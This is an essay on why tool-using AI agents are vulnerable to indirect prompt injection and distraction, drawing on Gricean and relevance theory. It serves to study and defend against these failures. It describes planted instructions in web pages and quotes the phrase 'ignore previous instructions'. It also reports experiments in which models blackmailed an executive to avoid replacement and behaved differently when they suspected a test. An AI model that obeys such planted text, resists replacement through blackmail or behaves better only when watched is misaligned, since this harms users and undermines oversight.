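# The presumption of relevance as a vulnerability for agents that read untrusted content

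## How tool-using agents come to read untrusted text

In the study of human communication, the presumption of relevance is people's assumption that a message is worth processing because its author chose it for them. If a colleague mentions over lunch that the lifts are out of order, the listener supposes the colleague had a reason to say so. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote for one another, and companies now deploy them as agents that search the web, read email and make bookings. Much of what these agents read comes from strangers, who did not write it for the person the agent serves and who occasionally write it to work against that person's interests. Irrelevant text can distract an agent from its task, and instructions hidden in a web page can redirect it. Whether something like the human presumption explains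 these failures is an open question, and the answer depends on how the text reaches the model.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. It cannot open a web page. A *tool-using agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as search, email or a browser and reading what they return, and ordinary software around the model does the actual calling. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

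1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools and notes on what each one does and how to call it.
2. The model writes a message addressed to one of the tools, for example a request that the browser open a certain page.
3. The application runs the tool and appends whatever comes back to the conversation as a new message.
4. The application runs the model again on the whole conversation, new message included. The model calls another tool or writes its final answer, and the loop stops when it marks its turn as finished.

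*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to resist hijacking, defines the model's *context* before each turn as four things: the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the application), the list of tools, the user's request, and the agent's actions so far, each followed by what the tool returned. Each turn adds one action and one result. Unless the application trims the context, a sentence that came in at the third turn is still there at the twelfth, when the agent is about to pay for something.

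Tool results are the only part of this context that comes from outside what Dhouib and colleagues call the agent's trust boundary. Any text in them written by someone with no authority over the task, such as the author of a web page or the sender of an email, is *untrusted content*. An agent needs this content because the user's request doesn't contain all the information the task requires, such as which hotels are available. But the loop makes misreading it more dangerous. A chatbot that misreads a page gives a bad answer, which its user may notice, while an agent can go on to send an email or delete a file before anyone has looked.

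### One sequence of tokens, with labels

The application converts the messages in the steps above into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them end to end before the model receives them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream that holds the system's instructions, the user's words, the retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning.

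Role labels are special markers that divide the stream by opening and closing each message and naming its source as system, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. The documentation page for vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.utils.harmony_render* shows, for example, the format used by OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A tool result in this format begins with a start marker, followed by the name of the function that produced it, the assistant as its addressee, another marker, and then the returned text.

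The application sets these labels, not the model or whoever wrote the web page, so the context usually contains a correct record of where each passage came from. The model may still not give that record due weight, because a label is only a few more tokens in the input and the model has to learn in training how to treat it.

Older software is built to separate instructions from data, rather than trained to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly built sites would run them. Developers fixed this by passing visitors' input through a separate channel that the database never interprets as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such channel because it only predicts the next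 token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions, so the vulnerability may never be fully eliminated. That seems right about how the models are built, but training may still teach a model to make the distinction most of the time.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers try to teach models an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources by authority. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, so that any third party could reach private data. They proposed that the model defer to the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system instructions first, followed by developer, user, and tool instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction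 Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines privilege as a level of authority based on how much the system's designer trusts whoever gave the instruction, so a sensible suggestion from a web page ranks below a foolish one from the user.

OpenAI's 2026 summary places tool text at the bottom of the ranking, but lets a model follow a low-ranking instruction if it doesn't conflict with anything above it. The *Model Spec* is stricter. It gives tool messages and quoted text "No Authority", so the model must treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has delegated some to them. The difference matters because hidden instructions often contradict nothing. A user who asks for a hotel has not explicitly forbidden the agent to email strangers, so a model that looked only for explicit conflicts could follow a hidden instruction to send such an email without breaking the summary's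 rule.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also takes the stricter position. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes search results, documents and tool outputs as "conversational inputs" and treats any instructions inside them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them but should take into account that the email contains them.

Delegation keeps the strict rule from being absurd. A programmer who asks an agent to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's README file, though the file arrives as tool output and the programmer never mentioned it. For such cases OpenAI gives its models four rules of thumb:

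- ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task;
- follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk;
- ask, when the user might intend an instruction but it could have serious side effects;
- otherwise make a best guess, and flag the assumption prominently in the final answer.

These are rules for judgement. No label in the token stream can apply them.

### Injection and distraction

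*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that plants text in material an agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker. It is called indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and instead leaves the text where the agent will come across it. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

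Such lines already appear on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two indexes of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70 per cent were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as headers and comments, so they were plainly meant for machines. Roughly 4,000 were meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. A site owner who wants to keep scrapers away is doing little wrong, but a thief would use the same method. The count is probably low, because the search looked for known phrasings such as "ignore previous instructions" and would miss an injection in ordinary prose.

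*Distraction* is a loss of accuracy or a change of action caused by irrelevant text, whether or not anyone intended it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, built a test in which the user, the agent and the surroundings are all benign. They divided the content on the agent's screen into content that helps with the user's goal and content, such as a coupon pop-up, that doesn't help and may suggest another goal. They then scored each action as correct, distracted (the agent followed the pop-up) or invalid.

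In the definition, "irrelevant" is best judged against the task. Text is irrelevant if the right action would be the same without it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Llama See, Llama Do* that if the word just means "lacks the information needed for the answer", it covers very different things. For a question about which continent Greece is on, "Messi is a football player" and "Greece is in Asia" are both irrelevant in this sense, though only the second looks like an answer. A passage can also share a topic with the task and still be irrelevant. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a test of agents that handle moderation requests for forums and shops, deliberately includes on-topic distractors that don't help decide the request, such as another customer's order with a similar flag that turns out to be fine.

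An injection succeeds when it achieves an adversary's goal, while a distraction is just an error. Dhouib and colleagues distinguish them by checking, at the end of an episode, both whether the agent fulfilled the user's request and whether the attacker got what they wanted. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker did. The two results can occur in any combination. An agent may book the right hotel but also leak the guest's travel plans, which a test of the booking alone would miss. Or an injected line may derail the agent without getting it to do what the attacker wanted, in which case the user gets no room and the attack has caused a distraction.

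### A hotel booking

Suppose a user is going to a three-day conference and asks an agent to book a hotel within walking distance of the venue, through a saved account on a booking site. The agent searches, picks a hotel two streets away and opens its listing. The browser tool returns the text of the page, some of it by the hotel, some by past guests and some by the site. Among the room rates are four passages:

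- (a) a note that the hotel has renovated its rooftop pool;
- (b) a comment claiming that the conference has moved to an exhibition centre across the city;
- (c) a line telling AI assistants to email the guest's full itinerary to an address the user has never heard of;
- (d) an instruction to complete the booking by entering the confirmation code that the site sends to the guest's inbox.

All four arrive in one message, under one tool label.

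A good agent reads the pool note and leaves it out of the decision, because this user asked for a short walk. The note is true, and the hotel put it there for readers who care about pools. If the user had asked for somewhere to swim, the note might have decided the choice, so no filter could mark it as irrelevant without knowing the request.

The claim that the conference has moved is harder to handle. The instruction hierarchy offers little help because it ranks instructions, and this is a statement of fact. If the claim is true, the hotel is in the wrong place, but if it is false, an agent that believes it will send its user across the city for three days. An anonymous comment is enough reason to check the venue but not to rebook, so a good agent looks at the organiser's own site. If the organiser confirms the move, the agent tells the user and searches again. Otherwise, it keeps to the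 original plan and perhaps mentions the comment. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to trust a well-established programming tool more readily than an unreliable website. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to audit what agents do, notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

The agent should not email the itinerary to anyone, and it should probably tell the user about the line. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary, and the article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward the matches. The recommended response is to write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. The hotel case is a little subtler because an itinerary is related to a hotel booking.

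The agent should fetch the confirmation code and enter it. Dhouib and colleagues use nearly the same instruction as their example of a legitimate one in a tool result. Like the itinerary line, the instruction has no authority of its own. Its authority comes from the user, who asked for a booking, and entering the code is part of making one. That request does not authorise entering the code on some other site. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool output would be safe from the itinerary line but would never finish a reservation. Dhouib and colleagues show a similar failure in a model trained against injection. At the equivalent step of an authorised password change, it stops and asks the user for a code it could have looked up itself.

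These passages differ in how they bear on the request and in how much damage would follow if their author were lying. An agent can't sort them by grammar, because the pool note and the conference claim are both statements, and the itinerary line and the confirmation step are both commands.

### Two questions and three explanations

Suppose the agent does email the itinerary. This doesn't show that it did so because the model assumed the line was there for a reason. Whether models presume that what is in their context is relevant is a separate question from whether that presumption causes the failures. A model might presume relevance in a harmless way, by mentioning the pool in its summary of the booking, and obey planted commands for some unrelated reason. It might also fail without presuming relevance at all.

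Research suggests three explanations, and more than one could be true. The first is an inherited presumption of relevance, in which models treat whatever is in their context as put there to be used because they learned from text that people wrote for readers. The second is *role confusion*, which Ye and colleagues define as a model treating text as coming from the role it sounds like, whatever its label, so that a command written in a user's style gains a user's authority. The third is *contextual entrainment*, Niu and colleagues' term for a token becoming more probable merely because it appeared earlier in the context. They found this effect even for single words picked at random.

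## The presumption of relevance in human communication

The idea that language models presume relevance comes from a theory about people. The philosopher Paul Grice began that theory in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) to explain how listeners understand what speakers leave unsaid. In one of his examples, someone asks about a friend who now works in a bank and hears that he is getting on well, likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest, but the listener looks for a reason why prison came up and infers that he might be.

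Grice thought that listeners presume relevance because they take conversation to be a joint effort. Under his Cooperative Principle, people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He added maxims about how much to say, truth and clarity, and a maxim of Relation, "Be relevant." In his analogy, someone mixing a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later.

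He wasn't satisfied with this maxim and admitted that he found it "exceedingly difficult" to say what kinds of relevance there are, how they shift as people talk, and how people legitimately change the subject. He also noticed that a speaker who gives too much information may mislead hearers, because they assume that the excess has a point. This is close to distraction, since the extra information can be true and mislead hearers only through that assumption.

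### Relevance as effect against effort

The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber kept Grice's idea that utterances raise expectations of relevance and dropped his maxims. Their *Relevance Theory* (2004) starts from how a mind handles any input, including sights and memories as well as remarks. An input is relevant to a person when processing it together with what they already assume produces a *positive cognitive effect*, a worthwhile difference to their picture of the world. The most important kind of effect is a conclusion that follows from the input and the background assumptions together, but from neither alone. For example, a traveller sees the train pull in, looks at a watch, remembers the timetable and concludes that the train is late. A false conclusion is also a cognitive effect, but it doesn't count as positive. An input can also lead a person to strengthen,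 revise or abandon an existing assumption.

Relevance comes in degrees. Other things being equal, an input is more relevant to a person the greater its positive cognitive effects, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Wilson and Sperber illustrate this with Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She rings her host to ask what is for dinner, and the host could truthfully give any of three answers:

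- "We are serving meat."
- "We are serving chicken."
- "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46."

All three answers are relevant to Mary, but "chicken" is the most relevant. It tells her everything that "meat" does and more. The answer with the sum in it is logically equivalent to "chicken", so it has the same effects, but Mary has to do some arithmetic to get them. Wilson and Sperber only compare the answers. They doubt that people put numbers on relevance, and they offer no formula for weighing effect against effort.

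They then state two principles. The first, the Cognitive Principle of Relevance, is that "human cognition tends to be geared to the maximization of relevance". They argue that evolution has shaped perception, memory and inference to pick out the inputs most worth processing automatically. Other people can exploit this tendency. A guest who wants another drink can leave an empty glass where the host will see it, and the host may draw the right conclusion without realising that the guest meant them to.

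If the guest waves the glass at the host instead, the situation changes. The guest now wants the host to know about the drink and also to recognise that the guest is trying to tell them. Wilson and Sperber call the waving an *ostensive stimulus*, an act or text openly meant to attract an audience's attention and convey something. Speech and writing are the usual examples. Their Communicative Principle of Relevance is that "every ostensive stimulus conveys a presumption of its own optimal relevance". This presumption has two clauses:

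- (a) the stimulus is relevant enough to be worth the audience's effort in processing it;
- (b) it is the most relevant one that the communicator was able and willing to produce.

Clause (a) is stronger than it looks, because an input is worth processing only if it is more relevant than anything else the audience could attend to at that moment. For an input to meet this standard, the audience may have to draw a stronger conclusion than the bare facts support. A host who just notices the glass can conclude that the guest *might* like a drink, but if the guest waves it, the host can usually conclude that the guest *would* like one.

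Clause (b) lets an audience learn from what a speaker leaves out. If a colleague says she has written a third of a paper, listeners can infer that she has written only a third, since a larger fraction would have been more informative and no harder to say. But the clause allows for speakers who don't know something or prefer not to reveal it.

The presumption also justifies a shortcut in understanding. Hearers try interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that satisfies their expectations of relevance, or give up if none does. This is reasonable because a speaker who wants to be understood will try to make the intended meaning the easiest to reach. Wilson and Sperber grant that the result may be wrong, and claim only that it is the best a rational hearer can do. The shortcut saves effort, but anyone who can guess what a hearer will find satisfactory can exploit it.

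### Deceivers want attention too

On Grice's account, the expectation of relevance rests on cooperation, so a hearer who knows that the speaker isn't cooperating no longer has a reason to expect relevance. Wilson and Sperber disagree, arguing that even a selfish, deceptive or incompetent communicator openly intends the audience to think the message worth processing, since otherwise the audience would have no reason to pay attention. A swindler who calls to say that there is a problem with your bank account is at least as keen as the bank would be for you to take the call seriously.

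The presumption of relevance comes with every open attempt to communicate, friendly or not, but it can be false. A lie that the hearer believes leads to a false conclusion, which is not a positive cognitive effect, so the lie only seems relevant in Wilson and Sperber's sense. Hearers allow for this when they understand a sales pitch and still reject it.

### What a mention is worth

How much can a hearer learn from the bare fact that somebody chose to mention something? An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, gives an idea. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that some detail matters to the hearer's decision. A helpful speaker mentions such details with probability 0.9 when they matter and 0.1 when they don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the detail matters, given that the speaker mentioned it, is

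(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

Now suppose that the speaker picks details at random. The speaker is then equally likely to mention a detail whether or not it matters. If that chance is 0.3, the probability that a mentioned detail matters is 0.15 / 0.30, so it stays at 0.5. The helpful speaker and the random one could use the same words. All the extra information comes from how the speaker chose them, specifically from the ratio between the chance of mentioning a detail that matters and the chance of mentioning one that doesn't. That ratio is nine to one for the helpful speaker and one to one for the random speaker.

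An adversary mentions whatever details serve its goal. Suppose it wants to waste the hearer's time, so it mentions a detail with probability 0.3 when the detail matters and 0.6 when it doesn't. The probability that a mentioned detail matters is then 0.15 / 0.45, or about 0.33, so a mention is evidence that the detail *doesn't* matter. A hearer who takes the adversary for a helpful speaker will estimate 0.9, nearly three times the correct value.

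Usually the hearer doesn't know which kind of speaker is talking. If four speakers in five are helpful and the fifth is this adversary, a speaker mentions a detail with probability 0.78 when it matters and 0.20 when it doesn't. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that a mentioned detail matters is then about 0.80. A hearer who presumes relevance does well on average but badly on the adversary's messages. The result also depends on the prior. Most details in a long document don't matter to any one reader, and if the prior is 0.1, even a helpful speaker's mention raises the probability only to 0.5.

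Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, discuss an example of Grice's with the same structure. Somebody invites a friend to play squash, and the friend displays a bandaged leg. The bandage alone is weak evidence that the friend can't play, because it might be fake or cover only a scratch. But the friend chose to show it in answer to the invitation, which suggests an injury bad enough to rule out squash. A plaster cast would be almost enough evidence by itself. The weaker the evidence shown, the more the conclusion depends on the intentions of the person showing it, and therefore on trusting that person.

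The calculation covers only whether a detail matters, not whether it is true. An adversary can do more damage with a false detail that would matter a great deal if true, such as the claim on the hotel page that the conference has moved.

### Accommodation

Speakers can also get a claim accepted without asserting it. *Accommodation*, a term introduced by the philosopher David Lewis, is silently accepting what an utterance takes for granted so that the conversation can go on. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) explains it by comparison with baseball. A batter may walk to first base after four balls. If he walks after three, he breaks the rules, and the count is still three. But in conversation, when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition "springs into existence" if nobody objects. This is why it sounds odd to say that "all Fred's children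 are asleep, and Fred has children". The first half has already established that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing.

Lewis's rule holds only other things being equal and "within certain limits", which he didn't spell out. He also described a version for permissions, using the example of a master and a slave. If the master tells the slave that an action is allowed, his saying so makes it allowed. The rule covers only what the master says to the slave, so a passer-by who used the same words would not change what is allowed.

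A hearer can accept a presupposition that is new to them without being gullible, by drawing an ordinary inference from the words of someone in a position to know. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) gives the example of Alice, who says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he can tell from her words that she takes it as settled. He assumes that she knows whether she has one, so he comes to believe it too. Her having a sister is now part of their *common ground*, the information that both accept and that both know the other accepts.

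A listener can accommodate a presupposition without believing it. Suppose Alice says at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Bob can leave the mistake uncorrected, because he knows whom she means and the drink doesn't matter to her point. For Stalnaker, common ground consists of what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, which may differ from what they believe.

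Accommodation, in which hearers supply and accept what a speaker presupposes, can also fail. If Alice says out of the blue that Sam is having dinner in New York tonight "too", Bob can't supply the presupposition because he doesn't know who else she has in mind. Hearers may also reject a presupposition that is implausible. Kissine and Pantazi (2021), in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, compare two excuses from a colleague who is late to a meeting. If she says that her car wouldn't start, listeners readily accept that she owns a car, but if she says that her camel wouldn't wake up, they balk at the idea that she owns a camel. Hearers also sometimes object when the presupposition is the main news. A father who hears "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week" may reply that he didn't know his child had a fiancé.

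But experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues, which Kissine and Pantazi review, suggest that accommodation can change what people believe, and not only what they politely accept, as in Stalnaker's account. In one, participants watched a film of a car accident and then answered questions, some of them about objects that weren't in the film. When asked "Did you see *the* ...?", which presupposes that the object was there, 15 per cent said they had seen it, compared with 7 per cent when asked "Did you see *a* ...?", which doesn't. In another, participants saw a slide with either a stop sign or a yield sign, and then answered a question that presupposed one or the other. When they later had to pick the slide they had seen out of two, 75 per cent chose correctly if the question had matched the slide, but only 41 per cent did if it hadn't, which is below the 50 per cent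 expected from guessing.

Kissine and Pantazi suggest that people expect conversational moves to be rational so strongly that they sometimes revise their own beliefs to keep that expectation. Participants may also have deferred to the experimenters, who asked the questions and presumably knew what was on the slides. Those who did so made much the same inference as Bob, but were misled.

### Understanding without accepting

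If people accepted everything they understood, liars would soon make listening more harmful than useful. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people protect themselves with *epistemic vigilance*, the checks they use to decide whether to believe or act on a message they have understood. The argument is mainly evolutionary. Communicators want to produce an effect on their audience, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better than the truth. Since people still rely on communication, they must be adjusting their trust well enough to benefit from it on average.

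A listener who presumes that an utterance is relevant can understand it without accepting it. Sperber and colleagues imagine a couple, Andy and Barbara, planning a dinner party. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy thinks of Joan as a badly paid junior academic. If he interpreted the reply so that he could agree with it as far as possible, he would take it to mean only that Joan has some money, which is true of nearly everyone and would not answer his objection. Instead, he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be relevant to him if he accepted it. He may then decide that Barbara is wrong.

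Sperber and colleagues call this attitude a "stance of trust" and insist that it is tentative. A hearer works out what a message would contribute if it were true, which does not require taking it to be true, even by default. The presumption of relevance likewise guides interpretation whether or not the hearer accepts it. The hearer may have good reason not to accept it, since the speaker may not know or care what is relevant to the hearer.

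The checks can begin before the hearer fully understands the message. Sperber and colleagues favour the view that a message sets off two processes at once, one working out its relevance on the assumption that it is trustworthy and the other assessing whether it is. Either process can inhibit the other, and distraction can make either fail. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody looks careless or aggressive.

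Hearers check both the content of a message and its source. They test the content against what they already believe. A reliable source must be competent, meaning that they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that they intend to share it with this audience. Competence and benevolence both vary with the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one might trust about Japanese prints in general, but less so when she is selling one. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of whether somebody is trustworthy.

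### The dispute over automatic belief

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had argued that acceptance is much closer to automatic. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested two philosophers' accounts of belief against each other. Descartes held that people understand an idea before judging it true or false, whereas Spinoza held that understanding an idea already involves believing it, and that rejecting it is a further step. The two accounts predict the same result when people have time to finish. If people are interrupted, Spinoza's account predicts that they will mistake false ideas for true ones but not the reverse.

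To test this, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they were learning Hopi words. A screen showed invented statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they judged which statements had been true.

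| | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False statements correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| True statements misremembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements misremembered as true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption worsened the students' memory for false statements but not for true ones, as Spinoza's account predicts. The students were not simply guessing "true" whenever they had forgotten. When shown statements they had never seen, they wrongly called 8 per cent false and only 3 per cent true. But the experiment was small, with each student seeing only two false statements with an interruption, and the asymmetry in the last two rows of the table falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

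In a higher-stakes test, described in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then had participants read about a criminal defendant and recommend a sentence, with some of the statements marked as false. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, participants who also had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime look worse as when they excused it. The essay says participants who could concentrate recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they excused it.

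Sperber and colleagues reply that the Hopi statements gave the students no reason to be vigilant. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is *not* a doctor, so the students had no use for the correction. But learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false suggests a good deal about Patrick. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements of this kind and found no automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default could notice that a situation calls for suspicion unless they were already vigilant.

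Plausibility also affects which mistakes people make. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world and reported the results in a conference poster, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, as Gilbert had found. When the statements were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people begin by believing everything. It seems more likely that they fill gaps in memory with whatever seems plausible.

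Spinoza's strong claim, that to understand is always to believe, still has defenders, including the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014). *Belief*, a philosophical paper that also defends it, points out that people later reason from what they accepted while distracted, as they would from a real belief. The claim fits the results of Hasson and Vorms badly. The dispute doesn't undermine the weaker claim that distracted people tend to keep believing plausible falsehoods even after being corrected.

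### Suspicion as an aid to understanding

On the account so far, the hearer first interprets a message and then uses vigilance to decide what to do with it. Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, proposes that vigilance also helps determine the interpretation. In an example she borrows from Sperber, Carol and John are at a party, and their babysitter normally leaves at midnight. Carol has arranged for the babysitter to stay until one, and doesn't know that John has found out. At half past eleven Carol is bored and says, "It's late." She wants John to think they must get back for the babysitter.

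If John assumes that Carol is honest, he will misunderstand her. He knows that she knows about the arrangement, so he will conclude that she means something else, perhaps the last train. He will understand what she is trying to convey only if he suspects her of deceiving him.

In another version, John is anxious about a delivery that Carol has never heard of, and no deception or special arrangement is involved. When she says "It's late", he thinks first of the delivery. That interpretation is highly relevant to him, so a naïve hearer would accept it. A more careful hearer would remember that Carol can't have meant the delivery, and would consider other interpretations until he thought of the babysitter.

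Mazzarella describes the difference in terms of what John expects. He may expect *actual* relevance, and stop at the first interpretation that is relevant enough to him. If he doubts what Carol knows, he expects only *attempted* relevance, and looks for an interpretation she might have *thought* would be relevant to him. If he doubts her honesty, he expects only *purported* relevance, and looks for one she might have thought would *seem* relevant to him. Sperber had treated these as separate strategies, but Mazzarella argues that there is a single procedure for understanding, and that vigilance lowers the expectation that guides it. She supports this with worked examples rather than experiments, but the examples are persuasive and show that a reader can be suspicious without ignoring anything.

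### The overhearer

Everything so far concerns the communicator's intended audience. Suppose a commuter on a train overhears a stranger say into her phone, "Use the side door tonight." What can he conclude?

He may conclude that she thought this was worth the attention of the person on the line. He can also work out roughly what she meant, probably that the main entrance will be shut, but only from that person's point of view. If he stops at the first interpretation relevant to *him* and thinks of the side door at his own office, he repeats John's mistake about the delivery.

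The overhearer isn't entitled to conclude that the remark is worth his effort, because both clauses of the presumption concern the speaker's audience and he isn't in it. She knows nothing about his plans, so she didn't choose the remark to suit them, and she hasn't asked him to use any door. He may still find the remark useful, as a host may find it useful to notice an empty glass. *Beyond meaningNN and ostension*, a paper in the tradition of relevance theory, argues that people use the same kind of inference on things that nobody meant to communicate. The overhearer just lacks the extra assurance that someone chose the message for him.

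The earlier calculation can be extended to the commuter, again with invented numbers. When the stranger mentions a detail, there is a 0.9 chance that it matters to her friend. Suppose the detail has a 0.7 chance of mattering to the commuter if it matters to the friend, and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. The probability that it matters to the commuter then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If his concerns are unrelated to the friend's, it stays at 0.5.

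Trust also works differently for the commuter. Sperber and colleagues point out that benevolence depends on the audience, so the stranger's goodwill towards her friend is no evidence of goodwill towards him. But he has one advantage over the friend, because she wasn't trying to influence him. If she had no reason to lie to her friend, what he overheard is probably true.

Most published writing falls somewhere between a private call and a message to one person. From the hotel's note about its pool, for instance, a reader can conclude only that the hotel expected some guests to care. But whoever wrote the line telling AI assistants to email the guest's itinerary meant it for readers like the agent. In Wilson and Sperber's terms, that line conveys the presumption of relevance to the agent in full, yet it is the passage on the page that the agent should be least willing to act on.

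## The view that models inherit the presumption

An agent reading a web page is usually an overhearer, because the page's author didn't know about the user's request. According to the inheritance view, the agent still reads the page as if someone had chosen its contents for the task, because it learned from text whose writers chose what to include for their readers.

Anthropic has come close to stating this view. Its paper *Agentic Misalignment* describes experiments that gave models a role at fictional companies, where emails revealed that an executive was about to replace them and that he was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him. Anthropic notes that the prompts put many important facts side by side, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. The models may therefore have been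 inclined to use all the information they were given.

Anthropic offers this as a possibility and didn't test it, and two of its other results count against a simple version. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement and any conflict of goals, the models still had the sensitive personal information, but none of them blackmailed anyone. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of the runs where it said it was being tested. If the model used the affair because it seemed planted, it should have blackmailed more often when it concluded that the situation was a test. But a model may also behave better because it suspects a test, so this second result is hard to interpret.

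### How a model could acquire it

A model could pick up the presumption from pretraining, from exercises and benchmarks, or from instruction tuning. Researchers have argued for parts of this explanation, and the rest is a reconstruction.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Authors tend to return to what they mention. If a story describes a locked drawer, someone will probably open it, and if a customer's email gives a delivery address, the reply will probably use it. To predict such text well, a model has to treat a mention as a sign that the detail will matter later. It can learn this from the correlation between mention and later use, without any idea of what authors intend.

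The correlation holds within a document because one author, or a few people in conversation, wrote all of it. An agent's context breaks this pattern because it combines the user's request with pages written by people who never saw that request.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) asserts the general form of this argument, that models partly mimic human conversational behaviour. The claim there is about politeness, however, and applying it to relevance is a reconstruction. One weakness of this application is that the web is full of menus, cookie notices and adverts that nobody refers to again, and a good predictor should learn to discount them. Pretraining would then teach a presumption of relevance that varies with the kind of text, roughly as a sensible human reader's does.

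Exercises could also teach a model to use everything it is given. In a typical school problem, the solver needs every number. If all of a model's training problems are like that, a model that uses everything will score as well as one that checks what it needs, so training won't favor checking.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) documents something similar in collections of questions. Most earlier datasets for training and testing question-answering systems were built on the assumption that every question has a well-defined answer. *CREPE* instead uses about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and around 25 per cent of them contain a false assumption. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, and the most popular reply explained that they don't. In an earlier dataset by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the share was under 5 per cent, probably because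 of heavy filtering. Xu and colleagues found such questions on the same forum and left them out of their data.

Yu, Min and colleagues don't claim that this filtering makes models presume anything, so that causal step is again a reconstruction. The filtering also removed false premises, whereas an agent's usual problem is surplus material. The nearest evidence on surplus material comes from arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. Not every dataset avoided awkward questions, either. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) credits SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test, with establishing the practice of asking questions that lack the information for an answer. A model trained on such questions can learn to notice missing information, but it gets no practice in noticing material that shouldn't be there.

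Instruction tuning is the later stage of training, which uses examples of good answers and people's ratings. Someone who pastes in a document usually wants the model to use it, so a rater who can see the document will probably mark down an answer that leaves it out. A model could learn from many such ratings that whatever a user supplies belongs in the answer.

This part of the account has only indirect support. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, cite two earlier papers which found that instruction-tuned models infer implied meanings better than their base models do. The finding fits the account because a reader has to assume that a speaker had a reason for giving a hint in order to understand it. But a reader who is good at understanding hints should also be good at recognising remarks meant for somebody else.

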